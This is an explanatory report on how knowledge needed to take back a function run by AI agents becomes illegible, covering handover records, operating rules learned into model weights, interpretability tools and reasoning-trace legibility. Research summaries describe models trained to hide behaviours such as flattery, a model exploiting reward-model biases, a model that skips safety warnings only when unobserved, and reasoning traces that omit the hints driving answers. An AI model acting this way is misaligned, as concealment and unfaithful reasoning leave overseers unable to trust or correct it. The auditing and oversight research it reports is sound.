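# Illegible operational state in AI systems: what people need to take a function back

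## What people need to take over a running function

Operational state is everything particular to a running function that a successor needs to continue it. In a benefits office, it includes which claims are waiting for a document, what officials have promised to tenants, which exceptions to the rules apply this month, and why a caseworker decided a disputed claim the way she did. Every organisation builds up such knowledge as it works and loses some of it whenever staff, contractors or computer systems change. This knowledge now also builds up in AI systems. *Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI* (LaPosta, 2026) describes businesses moving from AI that helps individual workers towards AI that carries out multi-step work with limited human oversight. Much of the state of that work then sits in the AI system and its supplier's software. State is legible if a competent person can read and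 understand it without the system that produced it, and some of the state that AI systems accumulate is illegible.

Resumption means people continuing the function from where the AI system stopped. It is harder than investigation. Someone investigating why one tenant lost her benefit can spend months on her file. People resuming the work need all the files at once, including the many in which nothing has gone wrong, and tenants need their money in the meantime.

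### How an AI agent works

Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its model weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it responds. They normally stay the same while the model is in use, so they hold no record of the claims it handles.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time: its instructions, any documents supplied to it, and the exchange so far. It has a maximum size. Once a session ends, that text no longer affects the model's answers unless other software has saved it and supplies it again.

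A model that only produces text can pay benefits by writing tool calls. A tool call is a request in a set format that other software carries out, for example to look up a rent account or send a letter. The software then adds the result to the context window. An agent is a model run in a loop with such tools. It receives a task, then writes a tool call, receives the result and writes the next call until the task is finished or a person stops it.

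A log is a time-stamped record of events, written automatically as they happen. A log of tool calls may show that a letter went to a tenant at 14:02 but not why.

### An invented example: the housing-benefit office

Suppose a city runs an office that helps low-income tenants with their rent. A company (the provider) supplies AI agents, and the city (the deployer) uses them under its own legal authority. The agents handle 12,000 open claims, manage 900 repayment plans agreed with tenants who were overpaid, and apply 40 standing exceptions to the usual rules, such as accepting a hostel manager's letter instead of a tenancy agreement. The AI service ends on Friday. On Monday, caseworkers have to pay the right people the right amounts, using whatever records remain.

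### The four kinds of operational state

The caseworkers first need to know where each case stands. Otherwise they ask for documents that tenants have already sent, and leave alone claims that are ready for a decision. This happened in the London borough of Hackney, though no AI was involved, after a cyber-attack in October 2020 cut the council off from its benefit systems for more than six months. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (20 010 923)* (2021) describes a tenant, identified as Miss B, who had sent proof of her son's disability allowance two days before the attack. The council did not raise her benefit until July 2021. It then paid her arrears back to March 2021 only, and could not say when she would get the remaining £1,100 or so. The Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (21 006 884)* (2022) describes another tenant, whose papers reached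 his file on 15 September 2020. Nobody had decided his claim when the systems failed, and he waited another year.

Most existing payments in Hackney continued. Ten days after the attack, the Hackney Gazette reported that 184 households had received housing benefit three working days late and that the council expected to pay nearly 5,000 others as normal. But the council could no longer change a payment when a tenant's circumstances changed. An office can therefore appear to have survived a takeover while its payments increasingly differ from what tenants are due.

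A commitment in progress is something owed to a person or body that has been promised or begun but not finished. Successors who do not know about it break it without meaning to. In the invented office, a tenant repaying £30 a month under one of the 900 plans appears in the accounts as someone with an overdue debt, so a caseworker may start debt recovery against her even though she has kept to the plan. Hackney made similar promises while it was restoring its systems. In March 2021 it told Miss B to pay what council tax she could afford and assured her that it would send no reminders for arrears until its systems worked again. An official who later saw the arrears but did not know about the assurance would have had good reason to send a reminder.

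Anyone can look up the published regulations, but the rules and settings in force also include local exceptions, thresholds and orders to stop, which often exist only inside the office. Without them, a successor applies the standard rule to someone who is exempt, or goes ahead with something a manager had forbidden. A restriction can also reach the successor in a weakened form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe" (2026)*, an experiment on agents that pass work to other agents, tested several ways this happens. A summary may turn a stop into a caveat. A deadline placed before the restriction makes the restriction look like a detail of work already under way, and mention of a similar case approved earlier can be mistaken for approval of this one. The experiment concerned agents, but a caseworker who reads "manager's approval may be needed" where the original read "do not suspend before a manager approves"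 is likely to make the same mistake.

The last kind is rationale, meaning the reasons for a choice, including the alternatives rejected and the conditions for revisiting it. Without it, a caseworker who finds that one hostel's residents do not need a tenancy agreement could cancel the exception and cut off people it was meant to protect, or keep it for years after its purpose has gone.

Handover formats tend to cover reasons least well. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP) (2026)*, a proposed standard for people and agents who share work, lists task summaries, current status, next action, blockers and active policy constraints as the contents of a shift handoff. These items cover case status, rules and some commitments, but not reasons. Yet people volunteer much of this material when they hand over work. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull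 and colleagues, 2026), 13 participants looked after simulated patients in a set of rooms, under time pressure and with interruptions, and then wrote a report for whoever came next. On average, 35 per cent of the clauses in a report held lessons from experience, including priorities, warnings and approaches already ruled out, while 56 per cent described the current situation. The share of lessons ranged from none to two thirds of a report, so a successor can't count on the outgoing worker to mention them.

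### Where organisations keep this knowledge

Management scholars call such knowledge organisational memory. The standard account is Walsh and Ungson's 1991 article in the *Academy of Management Review*, which more than 300 later articles cite, according to *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* Walsh and Ungson define organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's past that people can use in present decisions. They argue that it is spread across people, procedures, and the organisation's structure, culture and archives.

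Ackerman and Halverson's *Considering an Organization's Memory* reports an 18-month field study of a company helpline for questions about staff benefits. In one call it follows closely, an employee rang because an eye-care provider had no record of her cover. Joan, the helpline worker, opened a call record, copied the caller's number onto scrap paper and walked to another terminal, where the company's own database showed that the caller was covered. No routine existed for such a conflict. Joan asked Nichole, a senior colleague, who advised her to find out what the provider wanted and then refer the matter to the benefits department. Joan promised the caller an answer by the end of the next day. She then half remembered a similar case, rang the provider herself and got its agent to accept her word that the caller had cover.

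Ackerman and Halverson count nine separate states of memory in this one call, including the telephone system, a slip of paper, two people's recollections and the database. They conclude that no single "organizational memory" exists. They also argue that stored information loses its context when it passes from one group to another, because the receiving group would otherwise have too much detail to handle, and that whoever uses it later has to restore that context. Joan could do this because she knew which database had more authority, whom to ask, and when to depart from the advice she got.

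In an office run by agents, the procedures may sit in the agents' prompts, and the lines of authority in settings that determine which tool calls need approval. There may be no person who knows what to do with an odd case, as Nichole did. LaPosta calls the movement of operating expertise into prompts, tools or vendors "Knowledge Drift" and treats it as one source of what he terms organisational illegibility. His paper is a short proposal for a management procedure and reports no data, so it does not show how common this drift is.

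### Four conditions that a record has to meet

A usable record must exist, the people who need it must be allowed and able to get it, they must be able to read it, and it must be complete and true. A record can meet any three of these conditions and fail the fourth, so the caseworkers may be unable to take over the function even if the provider is right that "everything is recorded."

Hackney lost some records and could not access others. Most of its benefit records survived, but officials couldn't open them for months, and even after the systems returned they lacked full access at first. The borough's housing director told councillors that the attack had destroyed data for "a high number of cases" processed between July and October 2020, the Hackney Gazette reported. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, also notes that some data was lost completely. Time and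 technical work can restore access, but if a record is missing, officials have to ask the tenant for the information again. In the invented office, a closed account or a contract clause would be more likely to prevent access than a damaged disk.

People may be unable to use the records they receive. The city might get its 12,000 case histories as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, or as status codes whose key stayed with the provider. Even records in plain English can be unusable if there are too many to read in the time available. The helpline workers whom Ackerman and Halverson observed had to begin an answer within 45 to 60 seconds, so a search that returned dozens of documents was useless to them.

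Completeness and truth are the hardest to check from the records themselves. Joan's company database showed a caller as covered, and she learned that the provider's records were different only because the caller told her. Bishop and colleagues compared reports with the true situation and estimated how much searching each report would save a successor. The participants' own reports saved a median of 159 units of search effort, while reports that software compiled from those accounts and the automatic log saved 549. The participants' accounts contained misremembered names and places, and some of these errors passed into the combined reports because nothing in the log could contradict them. Reports made from the log alone contained almost no false statements and left a successor less to search for than the participants' own reports did, but they lacked some facts that only the participants had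 come across. No successor took over the task, so the figures are estimates of how useful the reports would be.

The practical danger for the caseworkers on Monday is that they can open and easily read a fluent summary but can't tell from it whether a repayment plan has been left out.

### Records without skilled people

Even with perfect records, the people taking over a function need time to understand them and act on them. If the city received a flawless file for each of its 12,000 open claims and a caseworker needed 20 minutes to read into each one, the reading would take 4,000 hours. Ten caseworkers on a 35-hour week would spend more than eleven weeks on it before they decided any new claims. Hackney had a version of this problem after its systems returned at the end of May 2021. The tenant whose papers had arrived in September 2020 waited until September 2021 for a new assessment of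 his housing benefit, and until February 2022 for one of his council tax. Nine months after the attack, the council told Inside Housing that staff were still working through the backlog and that full recovery would take some months more.

Sometimes people can't take over a function because they lack the expertise. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an attempt to refurbish an old warhead. The work required Fogbank, a material the government had last made in the 1980s. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make more. The problem cost $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year. GAO wrote elsewhere that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the expert staff had retired or left. In answers published by the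 Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency denied losing the knowledge but agreed that retirements had made the task harder. On GAO's account, the agency lacked the records, the people and the factory, and a late building schedule made things worse. The case therefore cannot show how much better records alone would have helped, though it is often told as a story about poor records.

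Good records stay useful where experts remain to use them. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that teams at the closed Rocky Flats plant documented every step in making plutonium weapon cores, and that its own staff still rely on those documents decades later. Los Alamos is a working weapons laboratory with many people trained to read them, whereas a city that has let its caseworkers go lacks the equivalent staff. *Understanding-First AI Engineering (2026)* concludes that delivering records does not show that the recipient understands them. It recommends asking the receiving group to apply the knowledge and identify what remains unresolved before anyone relies on the handover.

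### Why illegible state makes authority harder to take back

A city that lets agents decide claims can formally withdraw their authority by giving notice, but doing so may be impractical. Once the agents stop, tenants may lose out until caseworkers understand the claims, and staff have to reconstruct the agents' state. If that state is legible, the losses and the work stay roughly level over time, because each new exception or repayment plan comes with a record that a person can use. If it is illegible, they grow with every week of operation. After two years, officials who are unhappy with the service may reasonably judge that tenants are better off with a mediocre system that accounts for the 900 repayment plans than with competent people who don't know about them. The provider can make the same judgment when it sets the renewal price.

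LaPosta similarly argues that when nobody can reconstruct how decisions were made, the response to an incident turns into an argument over blame, and the organisation cannot safely reverse what was done. He proposes that organisations measure how long they take to explain a decision and how long they take to reverse it. These measurements would at least give the city figures to track before the contract ends.

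The people who might take the work back can also lose the ability to do it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies (2026)* examines AI developers that pass their own research work to agents. Staff there review only a small part of what the agents do, usually after other agents have checked it, and the paper predicts that oversight will weaken further as the delegated tasks become more abstract. The paper is mainly about loss of control over dangerous systems, but a housing benefit caseworker who sees one claim in fifty, already summarised by an agent, is also losing practice at the job she would have to resume.

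## Operating knowledge held in model weights

Through training, a model's weights can come to hold much of what an experienced caseworker knows about how the office decides claims, though they hold no record of individual claims. A provider can fine-tune a general-purpose model for the work by training it further on a smaller set of examples. It can also use reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Either method can create an operating rule that isn't written in any manual.

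### How an unwritten rule enters the weights

Suppose a housing-benefit office's manual gives tenants 30 days to send proof of income. For years caseworkers have also accepted proof up to ten days late from tenants who phoned before the deadline, but nobody has written this down. The office's AI provider fine-tunes a model on 50,000 past claim files and the caseworkers' decisions on them. For each file, the training software changes the model's weights slightly to make it more likely to produce the caseworker's decision. When proof was late, caseworkers mostly paid tenants who had phoned and mostly refused those who hadn't. After enough files, the model's decisions follow the same pattern, though the caseworkers and engineers may never have noticed it.

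Reinforcement learning can produce a tolerance that no caseworker ever applied, so the city can't recover it by asking a retired caseworker. If the provider scores decisions by whether they are upheld on appeal, and tribunals often overturn refusals that were based on late papers, training makes such refusals rarer. The ten days may become fourteen, or the phone call may stop mattering.

Fine-tuning can make a language model closely copy people's choices. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023), researchers fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-65B on people's choices between gambles, and it then captured those choices better than specialised psychological models did. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) uses a rule-learning task to compare a model tuned on people's answers with one tuned on the correct answers. The model tuned on correct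 answers scored higher on the task but matched people's answers poorly. A model that learns from an office's past decisions likewise learns what its caseworkers did, including where they departed from the manual.

Such a pattern may also spread. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports experiments on 20 datasets in which fine-tuning taught models a decision-making procedure. The training was meant to make the procedure carry over to new subject areas, and in many situations it did. In the benefits office, a tolerance learned from proof of income could also turn up in decisions about proof of tenancy, where the caseworkers had always been strict.

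Sometimes a model learns a pattern by accident. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found training examples that would explain this, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

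### Why nobody can look the rule up

A programmer can search an ordinary benefits program for the line of code that compares a date with a deadline, but a language model has no such line. It turns the tenant's file into lists of numbers, and each layer combines these with its weights to produce new lists, called activations, until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. The ten-day tolerance comes from a great many weights acting together on a particular file, and the same weights also contribute to other decisions, to grammar and to arithmetic. A city with a complete copy of the weights could run the model but couldn't find the rule in them.

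A benefits office could ask the model to state the rule it applies, but the stated rule may differ from the one that governs its decisions. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) gives an example from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to classify texts by whether they contain the word "bat" at least three times. The model's description mentioned that the word was repeated but left out the number. In a benefits rule, the missing number might be the number of days.

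### Probing with varied cases

A tester can send the model invented claims that differ in one fact and compare the decisions. If the model pays a tenant who phoned and whose payslip came nine days late, but refuses an otherwise identical tenant who didn't phone, the tester has found part of the rule. The same claim can produce different decisions on different runs, so the tester has to submit each claim more than once.

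Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test. An AI agent reads 30 responses to a prompt, picks out an unexpected behaviour, and then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell to 1 in 30. An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2, so a city could examine a thousand puzzling decisions for roughly $1,000 to $2,000. The measured effects of the edits are reliable, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause.

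Choosing what to vary is harder. Ten yes-or-no facts about a claim give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. If a tester varies the delay from one day to thirty but only uses files without a phone call, the model will enforce the deadline every time, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it follows the manual.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often an investigator finds a model's hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 unusual behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which used a helper model to write many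 varied openings for the target to continue. Most of the improvement came on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The improvement was modest on models that had learned from example conversations, which is closer to learning from past decisions.

A benefits model would not be trained to hide its rules, so they might be easier to find. But a city would need to find every rule that matters to its tenants, while each of these models had a single planted behaviour and the investigator succeeded if any one of ten guesses was right.

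### Fitting a simpler model

Another approach is to train a second model, called a surrogate, that imitates the first and that people can read. A common choice is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a decision. The city would list its claims in a table, with a column for each fact (days late, phone call, type of document) and a final column for the model's decision. Software would then search for questions that reproduce the final column. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting trees from neural networks.

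The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate and the model agree:

fidelity = cases on which both give the same decision ÷ cases compared

Extracted rules are judged by how well they match the model's decisions, whether or not those decisions are correct. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which extracts rules from a much simpler kind of classifier, therefore counts every disagreement with the classifier as a fault in the rules.

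A tree with 95 per cent fidelity may still be far from a full recovery. It decides 600 of the office's 12,000 open claims differently from the model, and caseworkers can't tell from the percentage which claims those are. Suppose a tree reproduces the published manual perfectly but omits the late-document tolerance, which affects 300 claims. It disagrees with the model on those claims only, so its fidelity is 97.5 per cent. Caseworkers who adopted it would refuse 300 tenants whom the model would have paid, and would have learned nothing beyond what was in the manual.

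*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes how a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate a whole system, can average out differences between the system's distinct regimes. If the surrogate is a decision tree, adding branches helps, but each branch makes the tree harder to read. Simple surrogates also imitate the original less well as it grows more complex. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested surrogates on neural networks of increasing size, where each surrogate only had to match the network on inputs close to a single case. The fidelity of ordinary decision trees levelled off or fell once the networks had two or three layers, whereas large language models have dozens.

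Exact recovery is possible for some systems. The survey describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every possible input. Finding that tree is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. A random forest also already consists of explicit tests, whereas a language model reads letters and case notes. Somebody has to decide which facts in those documents become columns, and a surrogate can't contain a rule about phone calls if nobody made a column for them.

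*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) comes closest to extracting a readable policy from a language model. It extracts rules from models that judge whether text is harmful, in the form "IF one concept is present DESPITE another". The late-document tolerance would fit this form well, as "pay IF the tenant phoned DESPITE late proof". The rules' fidelity to the model ranged from about 0.70 to 0.98, depending on the dataset. At those rates, the rules would give a different result from the model on between 240 and 3,600 of the 12,000 claims. A benefits decision also involves more than a yes-or-no judgement on one text.

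The city could fit a surrogate from archived files and decisions even after the AI service had ended, but it would cover only situations that had already come up. An agent that works through a sequence of steps is harder to imitate, because one wrong step leads the surrogate tree into situations missing from the archive. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by collecting the situations the tree reaches, adding the original agent's choices there to the training data and refitting the tree, which is possible only while the agent still works.

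### Reading the model's activations

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from its internal calculations. They need the weights as well as a running model, and the provider might not supply the weights.

Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into a small number of components from a dictionary learned in advance. People or other models label each component based on the texts that activate it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label may work well on one set of texts and fail on another. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, sparse autoencoders gave the investigating agent little help with any type of model.

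Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, produce English sentences instead. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. On three Claude models, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. The researchers used this method to find the faulty translations. Russian kept appearing in the descriptions long before the model wrote any, which suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" language.

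The same researchers gave auditing agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to act on 47 supposed biases of the software that scored it, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Agents with the new tool were better at finding the common cause of these habits, but they did not find significantly more of the individual habits. The individual habits matter most to caseworkers because they correspond to the rules caseworkers would have to apply when they took over the work.

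The descriptions are also unreliable about details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether they could pick out a true account from false ones. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. Against fluent accounts of the same activation with one to four false claims, it won only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A description might therefore show that a decision involved late documents but be little use for telling ten days from fourteen. More training doesn't necessarily help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that, under the standard method, further training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also increases unsupported detail. It proposes a training method that limits this increase.

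These tools can recover facts that a model can't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. It was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. But the researchers' improvements to the method did not make it better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in a different case.

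If they are right, this is a serious limit, because an operating rule states what would happen in different cases. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by asking an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They gave the agent sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a related question-answering tool. None of these improved on reading the transcript alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The natural language descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant fact and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect. Anyone with access to the model would learn more by running the edited prompt.

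*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) offers a possible reason why routine rules are hard to see. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, a matrix J describes how small changes in an activation affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. If h is the activation and W is the matrix that converts the final layer into words, then W × J × h gives a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, leaving aside a rescaling step. The highest-scoring entries form a short, readable list.

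In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these word-related components were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. The model could do a good deal without them. It broke lines of text at the right width although no numbers appeared in the readout, and changing the readable count from the forties to the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. The model could also still do simple classification when they suppressed the readable components, but its multi-step reasoning became much worse.

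The rule for late payslips may never appear in the readout if deciding on them has become as routine for the model as breaking a line of text. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks use the readable components. Their lists of concepts also don't show how the concepts are related, so "late", "phone" and "ten" could belong to a rule that tolerates a late payslip or one that refuses it.

Interpretability tools have so far recovered concepts, single facts and the causes of particular behaviours. None of these studies recovered a whole operating policy from a language model, and only the surrogate methods try to produce one. The training examples may be a better place to look. In the test with 47 biases, agents that could search the right part of the training data found the cause almost immediately and gained nothing from the new tool. That data described the biases outright, whereas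 50,000 past claims only show the tolerance being applied. A caseworker who sorted the late claims could still spot it. A rule that came from reinforcement learning leaves no such examples.

### When a new version replaces the old one

When a provider replaces a model, it generally can't transfer the fine-tuning adjustments, so it has to fine-tune the new model. If it uses the same past claims, the tolerance for late payslips may return with a slightly different limit, but if it relies on the manual, the tolerance disappears. The city's written rules stay the same, and the first sign of the change may be a tenant whose late payslip was accepted last year and is rejected now.

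Ordinary tests can miss such a difference. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes five pairs of models, each with one model that had a hidden behaviour and one that did not. The pairs were built for the study and were not successive versions of a product. One model failed to warn users of obvious dangers, but only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the response. The researchers collected 100 responses from each model with each of ten prompting techniques, but the results didn't distinguish the models with hidden behaviours from those without.

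Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on examples that openly showed the suspected behaviour, while allowing only a small share of the weights to change. When 5 per cent of the weights could change, the model that already had the behaviour took it up more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. An engineer could use this method to check whether a new version still tends to accept late documents, but would have to suspect that tendency first. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with alternatives in a realistic audit.

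A city that doesn't know what to suspect can run its archived claims through both versions before switching off the old one. If they agree on 99 per cent of 12,000 claims, caseworkers have only 120 to read. Some of the differences will be random variation or errors in one version. A cluster of claims involving late payslips and phone calls would give the office its first chance to decide whether it wants this tolerance for lateness, and to write it down.

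## Reasoning traces and whether people can read them

A model's weights don't show why an agent accepted a late payslip, but many models write out their working before they act. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In the invented housing-benefit office, the trace for one claim might record that the payslip came nine days late, that the tenant phoned on day 28, and that the manual requires refusal but similar claims have succeeded. To a caseworker taking over, this looks like the right record because it includes both the reasons for the decision and the alternative the agent rejected.

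However, a model writes out intermediate steps in a trace to reach a better answer, since each word it writes becomes part of the text it works from. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that providers train models to do this mostly with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. That training does nothing to make the trace useful to a caseworker. A trace also covers only one piece of work. If an agent agreed a repayment plan in March, a caseworker who reads June's trace may not learn that the plan exists.

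### AI judges and human readers

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used an AI judge to grade traces from five models on a scale from 0 to 4. The legibility grade estimates whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. The coverage grade estimates whether the trace contains every step needed to reach the answer. To check the judge, the researchers damaged some traces by encoding them, swapping in nonsense words or deleting paragraphs, and the grades fell, as they should. On hard science, maths and puzzle questions, the models scored 97.3 to 99.9 per cent for legibility and 95.3 to 99.4 per cent for coverage.

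These scores cover only traces that led to correct answers, and the judge did not mark traces down for length or wrong turns, which human readers do mind. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2 per cent for legibility with the AI judge, but people rated its traces much less favourably in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025). Four groups of 25 people each read a different account of the reasoning behind the same five answers. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, readers of the original DeepSeek-R1 traces gave 3.46 out of 5, and readers of short summaries of those traces gave 4.54. The original traces also took far more mental effort to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 study of how people find errors in traces, also complained of length and repetition, and lost track of the reasoning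 when a model corrected itself.

The gaps in coverage were small but would matter in a handover. In some traces, Qwen3 appeared to guess at a crucial step, or used a result supposedly recalled from a textbook without explaining it. Similarly, a benefits agent might write that "the usual exception applies", which a caseworker could read easily without knowing which exception it means.

### Weaker models as readers

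Roytburg and colleagues tested whether a reader can use a trace, with small language models as the readers. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They then gave a small model the opening part of a trace and asked it to finish the problem, repeating this with longer and longer openings. Their main measure is:

transfer utility = the small model's share of correct answers, averaged over all the points at which the trace was cut

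A city could run the same test on people by giving a new caseworker half of an agent's reasoning on a claim and seeing whether she reaches the right decision.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility. Its traces were concise and left out steps that a weaker reader needed. More accurate models tended to have somewhat lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39), with clear exceptions such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked first for transfer utility and was among the four most accurate models. Its traces were long and repetitive, so a city that asked its provider for shorter traces to save reading time might get less usable ones.

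The small models also checked whole traces for mistakes. On maths problems that most of the large models had got wrong, they scored 0.80 out of 1 when checking Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces and 0.47 when checking GPT-OSS-120B's. The score combines how many errors the checker finds with how many of the errors it reports are real. On the science questions, traces with higher transfer utility were no easier to check once the researchers allowed for length. The researchers suggest that the small models lacked the scientific facts they needed. Caseworkers who had never been told about the 40 local exceptions would be in a similar position. No people took part in these tests, and Roytburg and colleagues note that what helps a small model may differ from what helps a person.

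### When the language itself changes

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Jose, which found that leading reasoning models sometimes write apparently meaningless text in the middle of otherwise sound reasoning. Removing this text made the models perform considerably worse, so it must have helped them. This is consistent with the high grades from the AI judge, which covered only a few models on questions they had answered correctly.

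Sullivan and Koller call movement away from ordinary human language "language drift". They define it with Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

drift = average over prompts of KL(what people would write ‖ what the model writes)

The value is zero when the two match, and it grows without limit as the model becomes less likely to write things that people would. Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning sets no upper limit on drift when it rewards only the final answer. Fine-tuning on worked examples does limit drift, because it keeps pulling the model towards the language of the examples.

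They also trained three small models on school maths problems using each method. Nobody can calculate drift from human language directly, so they estimated it from how well other small models could follow the traces. These other models saw between none and nine-tenths of a trace, without the question, and had to guess what answer the trained model would give, whether or not it was correct. Traces from the Llama and Gemma models were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Traces from the Qwen model were not, probably because it could already do much of the task and had less to learn.

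Copies of the Llama and Gemma models trained in separate runs of the same reinforcement learning were also worse at reading each other's traces than the fine-tuned copies were. If large commercial models behave the same way, caseworkers who have learned to read one version's traces might have to start again with the next. This remains a conjecture, because the experiment covered only models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights and one set of problems.

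### Reasons the trace leaves out

A readable trace can still omit the real reason for a decision. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. In the best-known experiment, by Chen and colleagues in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

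Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 74.8 per cent, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A second method of classifying the same DeepSeek-R1 traces gave 94.8 per cent. A city cannot use any single rate to judge how far to trust its agent's stated reasons, because the figures for this one model were 39, 75 and 95 per cent.

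Acknowledgement also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9 per cent of those presented as an expert's opinion, and 35.5 per cent of those stating that the model had given the same answer before. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Earlier decisions and officials' opinions are ordinary influences in a benefits office, and traces may omit them more often than they omit improper ones. However, these experiments planted hints in exam questions and did not test habits learned in training, such as the tolerance for late payslips.

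Emmons and colleagues argue that when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, its trace has to contain real reasoning, so such traces deserve more confidence. On an easy problem, the model may settle on the answer first and then write a justification. Routine benefits claims are probably easy for current models, so this argument gives the least reason to trust the traces that make up most of the archive.

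Even when the real reason is in the trace, a reader may not recognise it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people the reasoning traces from simple maths problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40 per cent of the time.

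The test is stricter than a caseworker needs. In the paper's example, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which affects what the model writes next but is irrelevant to the sum. A caseworker wants to know which facts decided the claim. The result is still a reason not to treat the most persuasive sentence in a trace as the cause of the decision.

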